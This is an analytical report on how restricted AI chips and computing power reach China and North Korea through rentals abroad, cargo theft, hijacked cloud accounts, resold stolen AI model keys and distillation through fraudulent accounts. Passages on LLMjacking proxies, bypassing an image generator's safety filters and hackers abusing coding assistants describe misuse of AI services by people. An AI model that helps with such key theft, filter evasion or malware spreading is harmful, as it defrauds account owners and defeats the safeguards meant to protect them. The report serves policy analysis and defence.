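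There is less evidence on Alibaba. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that such training had increased steadily since Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. They did not name the sites or give the number of chips. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper, and Nvidia declined to comment. DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China, partly on Nvidia chips it had bought before the export bans.

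### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

No US agency publishes a count of the restricted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, but got no answer. Researchers have had to rely on press reports, tender documents and company accounts.

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate has a median of about a million H100e and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation that uses a range of possible sizes for each known project, narrow for INF Tech, whose chips reporters have counted, and very wide for the Oracle cluster in Johor. The model then adds ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered rentals.

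The INF Tech, Datasection and Aolani projects total about 53,000 chips, or roughly 120,000 H100e. That is only an eighth of ChinaTalk's median estimate, even with the whole Aolani plan included. Most of the estimate therefore comes from projects whose size is less certain and from the allowance for undiscovered rentals.

ChinaTalk published a second calculation, based on the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Both methods put China's total at about 2.8 million H100e. This agreement gives some support to the total but not to the rented share, because the totals would still match if ChinaTalk had overestimated rentals and underestimated Chinese-made chips by the same amount. The second calculation also involved a good deal of guesswork, as its author admitted.

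A month later, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e of American AI chips sold from 2022 through 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left 16 million, and excluding cloud capacity set aside for leading US developers left 11 million. After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, King concluded that about 9 million were available to rent.

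Chinese companies would have to rent every one of those chips to reach that figure, so it is an upper limit on what they use. King's lower limit of 670,000 H100e is the sum of the rentals that journalists and others have reported, including some capacity that is still to come. She thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. Her total leaves out any rentals the reports missed, which may explain why ChinaTalk's median is about 50% higher. The two estimates also draw on many of the same reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

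The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gave a similar figure in October 2026. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the institute estimated rented capacity at about 1 million H100e in 2026, out of 4.6 million available to China in total. It forecast 2.8 million out of 8.8 million for the end of 2027, which would raise the rented share from just over a fifth to almost a third. The institute made this forecast before the US restricted rentals in November, so it is better treated as an estimate of what Chinese companies might have rented without the new rule.

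A figure of around a million for rented chips is well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips, but the ranges overlap widely. The two figures also don't measure quite the same thing, because smuggled chips accumulate in China until they break down, while rented chips count only as long as the contract lasts.

### What renting and smuggling offer the buyer

Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s, or $54,400 per chip including the server, and had a three-year contract worth $406 million to support the purchase, according to MEXC. If that contract covers all the chips, the customer pays about $81,000 per chip over three years, or $3.09 an hour. Cloud prices normally include electricity, cooling and maintenance.

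On the black market, the same B200 would cost about $82,000 to $109,000, or 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and the buyer would still have to pay for electricity and repairs. Renting for three years is therefore probably cheaper than buying on the black market. A buyer that expects to run the chips for five or six years may spend less by buying smuggled ones, if it can keep them working without Nvidia's support.

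Black-market prices have since risen. In November 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a price of $2.8 million for a smuggled rack of B300s. Datasection agreed in May to pay about $512,000 for each eight-chip B300 server. If the rack held four such servers, the premium was under 40%, but if it held only one, the price was more than five times what Datasection agreed to pay.

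Renting also suits large projects better than smuggling does. A cloud company can order thousands of identical chips openly, install them with Nvidia's help and connect them in one network, while a black-market buyer may have to assemble a cluster from several sellers' stock. But the owner of smuggled chips decides what runs on them, can use them with private data that is not allowed to leave China, and does not have to store its models with a foreign company.

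Renting is also less secret than smuggling. A foreign cloud provider knows how much capacity a customer uses and could inspect its work, and US law allows intelligence agencies to collect information on foreigners from American cloud companies. Tan suggests this may be one reason the US government tolerated rentals for so long. An intermediary such as NauNau can keep the customer's name out of public accounts, but the people who run the cluster may still know it. The US government has much more difficulty observing a smuggled chip in a private data centre in China. Smugglers need secrecy because smuggling is a crime under US law, while companies that rented lawfully could sign contracts and go to court over them.

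The main weakness of renting is that someone else can end it, and in November 2026 several companies and the US government moved to do so. Early that month, Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their business had to be non-Chinese. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes this as a revenue threshold. Reuters then reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad before the US government acted, though some had only discussed the idea or made enquiries. Reuters relied on three unnamed sources, as Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) points out.

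On 16 November BIS issued a rule that requires licences for chips that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Two days later Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", regardless of when they began leasing. He said it would probably affect the timetable for Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

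By late November, some sellers had told neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A cloud company that wants to keep buying new chips may therefore turn away Chinese customers, even when the law would let it serve them. Nobody can cut off access to a smuggled chip in this way once it is running in China, although its owner may struggle to find spare parts.

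## Stolen chips and hijacked cloud accounts

People use the phrase "stolen compute" for three different crimes. Some thieves take servers and processors from lorries and warehouses. Others run their own programs on someone else's cloud account. A third group sells access to AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude, through accounts they have hijacked or opened under false names.

Stolen chips would have to reach China by the same routes as smuggled ones. Hijacking a cloud account is more like renting, because the chips stay in the provider's data centre, but somebody else pays. The documented thefts and hijackings involve far less computing power than smuggling or renting, and no published evidence links any of the hardware thefts described here to China.

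### Thefts from lorries and warehouses

Most of the reported thefts took place in the United States, many of them in California.

| Date | Goods | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | More than $7 million of Nvidia chips, from a Californian warehouse | Authorities linked a burglary crew to the theft |
| July 2025 | About $15 million of semiconductors and Apple products, from a shipment in Nevada | Police found the empty trailer in California two weeks later |
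| April 2026 | 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules, on the way from Mississippi to Texas | No recovery reported |
| August 2026 | $11.4 million of Nvidia hardware, on the way from Oakland to Texas | No arrests announced by early November |

The chips stolen in December 2024 were due at a Supermicro site in San Jose within a day (Rogelberg, 2026, *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*). The timing suggests that the thieves knew the delivery schedule. Authorities have linked a Southern California crew to $22 million of thefts over five years, mostly of technology hardware, according to Briefly's *As Bay Area tech companies rake in billions*.

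In the Oakland case, a truck collected six pallets on 29 August as planned. Authorities identified it as a food transport company's vehicle, and investigators lost track of it in San Bernardino County (ABC News, *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist*, 2026). The victim went to the police 15 days after the pickup, and by then the hardware could have been on a ship.

Many thieves pose as a real haulage company rather than use force, a tactic the FBI publicly warned about in April 2026. Others reportedly use violence. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) relays a Wired account of two trucks whose security escorts were hit by other cars. The trucks drove on and vanished with their drivers, who may have been involved. Wired could not independently verify the incidents, though two people in the freight industry had heard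 of them.

Some thieves know much less about what they are taking. In September 2026, a crew stole two trailers from the self-driving truck company PlusAI, one of them with Nvidia's logo on the side. The trailers held 40,000 pounds of sand, which the company uses as test weight, and police recovered them the same day, according to *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026).

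Thefts from inside data centres seem to be much rarer. The best-known case did not involve AI chips. In four burglaries in Iceland in the winter of 2017–18, thieves took 600 cryptocurrency-mining computers worth more than $2 million, CoinGeek reported. A working data centre has guards, cameras and access records, and its operator notices at once when a server stops responding. A lorry on a motorway has fewer of these protections, and its owner may not expect news of it for days.

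### Where the stolen hardware goes

David Warrick, an executive at Overhaul, which sells protection against freight theft, says the thieves belong to international rings that smuggle products to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. He did not give Rogelberg an example of a stolen shipment that reached any of those countries. Olaf Groth, a business professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that the chips could be going to China but that "we don't know".

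High prices abroad give thieves a reason to export stolen chips. Groth said that a chip costing about $550,000 in the United States sells for $1 million or more in other countries. He must have meant a whole server, since Datasection agreed to pay about $512,000 for one with eight B300s. But thieves need the higher foreign price less than smugglers who buy their servers, because they haven't paid for the hardware. They can profit even at half the American price, and they can avoid customs by selling at home.

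Stolen hardware can also be difficult to sell at home. Manufacturers record serial numbers, and companies that spend millions on equipment usually want proof of ownership, according to TechRadar's *AI data center supplies hit by cargo thieves*. Buyers on China's black market may care less because they already do without Nvidia's warranty and support, so they lose little more if a serial number is listed as stolen.

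In late 2021, thieves took a load of gaming graphics cards from a truck in California, and some later turned up at a shop in Vietnam, according to PC Gamer's *GPUs stolen in California truck heist turn up in Vietnam retailer*. The case shows that thieves can find buyers in Asia, but it is weak evidence about where eight-chip servers go, because the cards were consumer products that a shop could sell one at a time.

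Even if every stolen chip went to China, theft would be a minor source of its restricted chips. Overhaul has tracked more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment. That would buy about 6,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or about 2% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The real share is probably smaller, because much of the stolen equipment is cables, switches and cooling systems. Overhaul will have missed some thefts, but the total would reach a tenth of Epoch AI's list only if it had missed 80% of them.

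However, Overhaul says thefts of AI equipment have risen 34% since 2024 and their value has more than doubled. Verisk CargoNet, which collects theft reports from across the freight industry, found a similar shift towards expensive goods. In a recent quarter, the number of thefts fell 26% from a year earlier, while the value of the stolen goods more than doubled.

### Running programs on someone else's cloud account

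Cloud customers prove who they are with passwords or digital keys. Anyone who obtains these can start machines in the customer's name, up to the provider's limits for that account. The thief gets computing power without paying and looks to the provider like an established customer.

The owner of a hijacked account often finds out from the bill. Some find out sooner, when a spending alert goes off, machines appear in a region where they do no business, or their own programs stop because the account has reached its limit. Providers also look for sudden changes in use and may warn the customer or suspend the account. They sometimes cancel the charges, but the owner cannot count on it.

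For years, attackers have usually hijacked cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Miners earn coins by doing huge numbers of calculations, which is seldom profitable for anyone who has to pay cloud prices. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2022 that one group's victims were billed about $53 for every dollar the group mined. The thieves care more about speed than efficiency. Amazon described a November 2025 campaign in which attackers had mining software running within ten minutes of first gaining access.

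A thief can also open accounts under false pretences. In 2021 Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, used sham companies to obtain about $3.5 million of computing from two American cloud providers, and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency with it. He persuaded the providers to raise his limits and deflected their questions about unpaid bills. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. His conviction makes the case firmer evidence of how much one person can take than most estimates by security companies. The case had no reported connection with China.

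Attackers have also targeted AI chips. In February 2026 Sysdig described a break-in at an Amazon cloud account in November 2025. After failing to start more powerful machines, the attacker started one with eight A100s, which together have about as much computing power as two and a half H100s. The machine cost $32.77 an hour. The attacker began to install software for training models but gave up the machine after a few minutes. The setup instructions referred to an online code repository that did not exist, which suggested to Sysdig that an AI model had written them.

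### Reselling access to AI models

Many thieves now want to use finished models. A company that uses Claude or one of OpenAI's models through a cloud provider pays for each token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. A thief who has the company's key can send requests to the model at the company's expense. The thief does not control the chips, so he cannot use them for anything else.

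Sysdig named this crime in *LLMjacking* (2024), after the large language models (LLMs) that attackers were using. Its researchers had found people testing stolen keys against ten AI services, apparently to sell access. They calculated from the provider's usage limits and prices that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day in the worst case. Later in 2024, Sysdig raised the figure to more than $100,000 a day for a newer, more expensive model.

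Actual bills can also be large. In early 2026 a small software company that normally spent $180 a month reported charges of about $82,000 in two days after someone used its key to Google's Gemini models.

Resellers usually run a proxy, a server that forwards customers' requests using stolen keys. If the owner cancels one key, the proxy switches to another, and customers may not notice. In early 2025 Sysdig found a proxy that charged $30 for a month's access. In four and a half days, its customers had used more than two billion tokens, which cost the owners of the keys almost $50,000.

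Some customers use the stolen access for sexual role-play. Permiso, another security company, deliberately left a key exposed in 2024 and recorded about 75,000 successful requests over two days, nearly all for that purpose. Other customers live in countries that the model's developer does not serve. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so resellers there have ready customers, some of whom may not know how the reseller got its accounts.

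In December 2024 Microsoft filed a civil suit in Virginia against one such group. It accused ten unnamed people of using keys stolen from its customers to reach OpenAI's image generator and of selling others the means to do the same. Buyers allegedly used the service to bypass the generator's safety filters. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and announced that it was preparing to refer the matter to the police. These claims are allegations, and the case concerned harmful images rather than a shortage of chips in Asia.

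The trade was still active in 2026. Pillar Security reported in January that its decoy servers had recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. It linked the attacks to a website that sold discounted access to more than 30 AI services. An attack session on a decoy is not a successful theft, so the count is a better measure of how hard people are looking for access than of how much they get.

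The largest published case linked to China mainly involves false registration. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One proxy network allegedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic did not say the usage went unpaid, so its complaint is about who used the model and why. Anthropic competes with these developers and did not publish the account records behind its accusation. Better identity checks might have prevented some of these accounts, but they would do little to stop a thief who uses a real customer's key.

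### Why stolen accounts are a poor way to train a model

An AI model answers a question in seconds, and each answer is independent of the others. Cryptocurrency mining also divides into small, separate jobs. A thief can therefore spread either kind of work over many hijacked accounts, so that losing access to one account does little harm to the work.

Training can't be split up this way because the chips have to keep exchanging results for weeks. Matching the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for its V3 model would take about 800 machines like the one in Sysdig's case, joined by fast links. Cloud providers rarely have that many connected machines free and usually negotiate such an order with the customer in person. Machines in 800 hijacked accounts would not have the necessary links.

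The cost would also expose the thief. DeepSeek put the rental value of V3's training at about $5.6 million. Even if a hijacked account could supply $46,000 of suitable computing a day, the thief would need four months in which neither the owner nor the provider stopped the theft. Parks obtained more than half of that value by fraud, so stealing that much is possible, but he took it in pieces that did not have to work together.

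These problems have partial solutions. Developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one if the machines fail, although a thief would still have to find another cluster of similar size. Researchers have also trained models across distant data centres with much less communication between them. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters this way, using machines on three continents. The model is small by current standards, and the people who supplied the machines took part willingly and kept them running.

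Stolen model access provides even less computing power than the bills suggest. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter it uses. If the models behind the $30-a-month proxy that Sysdig reported used 100 billion parameters per token, the two billion tokens took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is 250,000 times as large. The developers do not publish their models' sizes, but even with ten times as many parameters, the training run would still be 25,000 times as large.

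A developer can train a new model on the answers of someone else's model. This is called distillation, and it can pass on some of the older model's abilities for much less than it cost to develop them. Anthropic says the three Chinese companies were doing this. If each exchange used 5,000 tokens and the model had 100 billion parameters, all 16 million exchanges would have taken about 1.6 × 10²² operations, less than a five-thousandth of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The companies would still have needed to own or rent chips to train on the answers.

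## North Korea's access to AI chips and computing power

There is no public proof that North Korea has any of the advanced AI chips that reach China. Researchers have identified gaming cards, an old data-centre card and a phone chip in use there. One news report, based on an anonymous source, describes state agencies ordering much more powerful processors through Chinese traders. North Korean hackers and IT workers use commercial AI models. The hackers also steal enough money to buy a lot of computing power if someone will supply it.

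### What the sanctions forbid

The UN Security Council passed ten sanctions resolutions against North Korea between 2006 and 2017. Resolution 2397 bars every country from selling North Korea machinery and electrical equipment, including computers, graphics cards and chips. Resolution 2270 forbids supplying anything that could strengthen its armed forces, and Resolution 2321 restricts scientific cooperation, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). 38 North is a research project of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

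These resolutions bind China, which voted for them. Chinese customs officers therefore have a duty to stop graphics cards headed for North Korea, but no duty to enforce US chip controls.

US rules are also much stricter for North Korea than for China. Almost everything subject to the EAR, apart from most food and medicine, needs a licence to go to North Korea, so chips need one whatever their total processing performance (TPP). A shop in north-east China can legally sell an Nvidia gaming card to a local student, but anyone who sends the same card over the border to North Korea without a licence breaks US law. A 2016 presidential order also forbids Americans to supply North Korea with services, so an American cloud company could not lawfully rent it computing power even in the years when it could rent to Chinese customers.

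A UN Panel of Experts reported twice a year on violations of UN sanctions on North Korea until its mandate expired on 30 April 2024, after Russia vetoed an extension. That October, 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. By May 2026 the team had published one report on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and another on its hacking and IT workers, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Some Council members appear to think the team has less authority than a body the Council appoints.

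The membership of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) hampers its monitoring of computer hardware in particular. The team relies on governments' submissions, companies' intelligence and open sources, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). China and Russia, North Korea's only land neighbours besides South Korea, do not take part. China holds the customs records and border police reports that would best show what crosses its border with North Korea.

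### The processors researchers have identified

In June 2026 the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state think tank, named three processors that it said North Korea uses for AI and military purposes: Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820. INSS said the country obtained export-controlled graphics cards through illicit networks in China and elsewhere, according to *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026*, from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* gives the card in an earlier INSS study, published in November 2025, as an "RTX 2700". Nvidia never made a card with that name, so it was probably the RTX 2070.

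Daily NK, a Seoul news site with sources inside North Korea, found even older equipment at Kim Il Sung University, one of the country's best, where laboratories used GTX 980 gaming cards. Researchers working on number-plate recognition appeared to have trained their software on ordinary computer processors because they lacked good graphics cards.

The figures below are approximate and come from the manufacturers' specifications, with the H100 for comparison.

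| Processor | Type | Released | TPP | H100e by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GTX 980 | Gaming card | 2014 | 150 | 0.01 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 820 | Phone chip | 2015 | Under 100 | Under 0.01 |
| Nvidia Tesla P100 | Data-centre card | 2016 | 340 | 0.02 |
| Nvidia RTX 2070 | Gaming card | 2018 | 960 | 0.06 |
| Nvidia H100 | Advanced AI chip | 2022 | 15,800 | 1 |

None of the first four is an advanced AI chip. The US rule of October 2023 does not cover any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 1,600, and the highest TPP among the four is about 960. Headlines about "banned" Nvidia processors are accurate only because it is illegal to send almost any American computer part to North Korea. A trader in China can buy all four second-hand without deceiving anyone.

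This evidence is better at showing what North Korea has than what it lacks. University researchers may describe their equipment in a paper, but a military laboratory with smuggled H100s would have good reason not to disclose them. Papers also appear long after the work begins, so the hardware they describe may be out of date.

The number of published papers is an incomplete measure of North Korea's AI work. In 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), Hyuk Kim counted 161 papers possibly related to AI from 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th out of 160. The database left out North Korea's domestic journals, where much of its AI work appears.

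About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, some at universities on the Entity List. A North Korean researcher could in principle run experiments on a Chinese partner's computers without importing a chip. This is an inference from the co-authorships, and Kim did not report any such case.

### Chinese traders and the border

The only report that points to advanced chips comes from Daily NK. In January 2026 a source in China told the site that North Korean trading companies were importing large quantities of computers and parts. The source said that powerful state agencies overseeing hacking teams or military research had ordered top-of-the-line graphics processors. Chinese customs would not clear sanctioned goods, so the companies smuggled them across the border from Liaoning and Jilin provinces.

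Daily NK reported that the best processors cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that some agencies were willing to pay. That price would fit an H100, but the source gave no model, quantity or proof of delivery. Daily NK presumed, without direct evidence, that the processors were for hacking, weapons development and AI.

There is more evidence of a trade in ordinary computer equipment. ISW cites a December 2025 report by the news service NK News about a Chinese trader who says he sold more than 2,000 computers and graphics cards to North Korea. Lee reports in *North Korea's trade with China reaches 6-year high* that NK News also counted at least 32 temporary crossings on a 98-kilometre stretch of the border. Smugglers had used the crossings to move trucks and precision machinery, and the illicit trade had spread to computers and graphics cards.

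In another Daily NK report, a source said about 200 North Korean trade officials went to China with orders to buy at least 10,000 each of items such as monitors, mice and keyboards. Some parts go on sale to the public. Daily NK found foreign graphics cards advertised in a North Korean payment app.

Even if all 2,000 items in the trader's account were RTX 2070s, they would provide only about 120 H100e of computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China is more than 5,000 times as large.

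North Korea has networks that can move small, valuable goods. In July 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on six people in China, along with several companies, for buying parts for North Korea's weapons programmes. The network repackaged goods and hid the "true end-user" from manufacturers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Sanctions Chinese People, Companies Sending Weapons Parts to North Korea* (2024). The sanctions were administrative and did not require a trial.

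A criminal case offers firmer evidence. A Chinese man named Wen, acting on North Korean orders, bought guns in Texas and shipped them from California in a container that supposedly held a refrigerator. The container went to Hong Kong and then to the North Korean port of Nampo, according to the US Department of Justice. A court sent Wen to prison. An eight-chip server is about the size of a small refrigerator and could travel the same way. But neither case involved AI chips, and no known prosecution or seizure has involved an advanced AI chip bound for North Korea.

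### Russia's part

Russia has helped North Korea most clearly by ending the UN panel. The two countries also signed a treaty in June 2024 that promises cooperation in science and technology, including AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. North Korea had sent about 21,000 personnel to Russia by the end of 2025, by a South Korean institute's count, so Russia has reason to help it in return.

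No published evidence shows that Russia has compensated North Korea with AI chips. Russia is itself under US export controls and has to obtain advanced chips through intermediaries, so any it gave away would have been difficult to get. Software, training and experience from the war in Ukraine would be easier to share and much harder for outsiders to detect.

### Renting computing power

In January 2024 Hyuk Kim of 38 North warned that North Koreans could rent A100s and H100s from commercial cloud services and so avoid controls designed for physical goods. Many news reports repeated the warning. Data Center Dynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers* pointed out that Kim did not accuse any provider of having North Korean customers, and mentioned shell companies as a likely way to gain access.

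North Korean IT workers already have some of the skills needed to open cloud accounts under false identities. *How North Korea turned its tech talent into a global money-making machine* (Kim and Reddy, 2026) describes how thousands of them take remote jobs under false names and send their pay home, and how some have worked for very large companies. They have also learned to pass online identity checks by manipulating the photographs and live images that websites ask for, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026). A person who can open a freelancer's account this way could probably open a small cloud account too, though a large order would be harder.

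Some of the workers look for jobs at AI companies. Michael Barnhart, an investigator who tracks them, watched one worker interview with an AI company on the same day that about 20 others expressed interest in him, all for jobs in AI development. Some workers have permission from their superiors to steal their employers' technology. An engineer at an AI company might also have access to its rented chips and could run a small computing job of his own among the legitimate ones. No published case shows a North Korean using an employer's chips this way.

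In October 2026 the Justice Department charged 14 people with helping North Korean workers get American jobs, made two arrests and seized 187 computer devices, as Reddy (2026) reported in *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*. Most of the devices were probably laptops that employers had sent to addresses they thought were their workers' American homes, since helpers in earlier cases kept such laptops running for workers abroad.

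One North Korean group appears to have rented computing power with stolen money. In 2023 the security company Mandiant reported that hackers it calls APT43 had probably used stolen cryptocurrency to pay for mining services, which gave them newly mined coins with no visible link to the theft. The case shows that the hackers found companies willing to take their money, but it provides little evidence about their access to AI chips, because most Bitcoin mining runs on specialised machines that can't train an AI model.

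### Using other people's AI models

The evidence that North Koreans use finished AI models is much stronger, because developers can see their own users' requests. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI said they had closed accounts linked to a North Korean hacking group, which had used OpenAI's models to research experts on the region, draft phishing messages and write simple scripts. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies. The companies did not publish the records behind these attributions.

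Barnhart saw a worker in an interview copy live subtitles of the interviewer's questions into a language model and read out its answers. From the third quarter of 2025, workers also used faked images and altered voices more.

In November 2026 Google described break-ins at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe by a suspected North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. The group used AI to help deceive its targets and then abused the targets' own coding assistants to spread malware, as Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*.

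None of this takes much computing power. A few thousand requests a day would be a tiny fraction of a commercial model's traffic, and export controls on chips don't prevent such requests. But the developer can close an account once it recognises the user, which gives North Korea a reason to want models it can run itself.

### What a few hundred good processors could do

Money would not be an obstacle to North Korea buying AI chips. Its hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025 (The Star, *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, 2025), and the US State Department put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). The FBI also blames North Korea for stealing about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 (The Record). The Justice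 Department has court permission to seize more than $1.2 billion of that (Reddy, *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft*, 2026).

At the top black-market price of $50,000 each, 400 H100s would cost about $20 million, or 1% of the 2025 thefts. They would fill 50 servers and draw about half a megawatt, plus cooling. North Korea is short of electricity but could supply that much to a project it considered important, and the servers would fit in an ordinary-looking building. About 175 B200s would provide the same computing power, and renting them would cost around $4.7 million a year at the hourly price implied by the Datasection contract in Japan.

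With 400 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 20 years. Repeating DeepSeek's training of V3, which used 2.8 million chip-hours, would take nearly ten months if the North Korean engineers were as good as DeepSeek's and nothing broke down. North Korea would have no reason to do this, since anyone can download V3.

Adapting a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, because the model's developers have already done most of the computing. Hyuk Kim gives the example of a civilian model that recognises objects from the air, which North Korea could train further on pictures of military equipment. A student or trader can bring the model into the country on a hard drive, and export controls on chips will not prevent this.

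Even the gaming cards can run a language model. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up four gigabytes and fits on a single RTX 2070. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 gigabytes, so it would need at least five RTX 2070s and run slowly on them, but it fits easily on one H100. A few hundred H100s could run much larger models for thousands of hackers and IT workers at once, and no American company could read their requests or close their accounts. INSS expects North Korea to use AI to sort stolen data, write phishing messages and help create malware.

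The known military research is also modest. In a 2022 paper, two North Korean scientists described training software to make decisions in a battle simulation. The software was rewarded for winning, surviving longer and hitting the enemy with a larger share of its shells. The scientists did not give enough detail to calculate how much computing power they used, but researchers can train software to play simple games on one desktop computer. Even the Snapdragon 820, a phone chip, may be useful for military work, since it is small and light enough for a drone to carry and use to recognise targets. State media have shown Kim Jong Un watching tests of attack drones that reportedly use AI, though how well they work is unknown.

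Chinese companies want hundreds of thousands of chips because they are trying to build models as good as America's and serve them to hundreds of millions of people. North Korea has no comparable AI industry, and few of its citizens have internet access. Its known aims are to steal money, earn wages abroad, watch its population and improve its weapons, and a small cluster running downloaded models would help with all of them. A Chinese dealer could sell 400 chips to a North Korean front company without noticeably reducing the supply, since that is less than a thousandth of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China by the end of 2025.

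## What the diverted computing power is used for, and whether the leaks defeat the controls

Most of the evidence about who uses restricted chips concerns Chinese developers of large language models. By late 2026 there was good technical evidence that four of them had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but not of where the chips were located. The evidence of military use is weaker, consisting mainly of small purchases by universities and untested statements in US indictments.

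By one estimate, smuggling and renting have roughly doubled China's AI computing power. American officials, Nvidia and outside researchers disagree about whether that makes the controls pointless or only weaker.

### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

The best-known accusations concern DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose low-cost models alarmed American investors in early 2025. That December, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported, from unnamed sources, that the company was developing a model on several thousand Blackwell chips. Smugglers had taken the equipment apart abroad and brought it into China, according to the summary in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia said it knew of no "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and then moved, and that such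 smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips*. Three months later, US prosecutors alleged that the Supermicro defendants had used thousands of replica servers to hide a diversion, which makes the method more plausible but is not evidence that DeepSeek used it.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to Arab News's version of the story. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek again did not respond.

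*DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April and said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors for training. The official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips, but some remained.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) reports signs of these chips in the published files of Chinese AI models. A developer starts by filling a model with random numbers. Their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and training changes the numbers without erasing every trace of the originals. The researchers recovered these traces and searched about six trillion combinations of starting values and layouts for ones that reproduced them. The traces in six models matched Blackwell chips.

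Chance is not a plausible explanation for the matches. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. In a search of that size, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma, but the best match for each of the six models was at least 49. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. According to Сизов (2026), in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, Will DePue, who wrote the analysis, used to work for OpenAI, a competitor of these companies. But anyone can download the models and repeat the test.

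The traces come from the chip that created the starting numbers. DeepSeek could have begun training on Blackwells and done some of it on Huawei's chips, so its own account may be partly true. The traces also don't show where the chip was, which largely determines whether DeepSeek's use of it was legal.

| Developer | Models that match Blackwell chips | Public claims about where the chips were |
|---|---|---|
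| DeepSeek | V4-Flash, V4-Pro | China, according to an unnamed US official and other unnamed sources |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro | Thailand, according to a named White House official |
| MiniMax | M3 | None found |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | None found |

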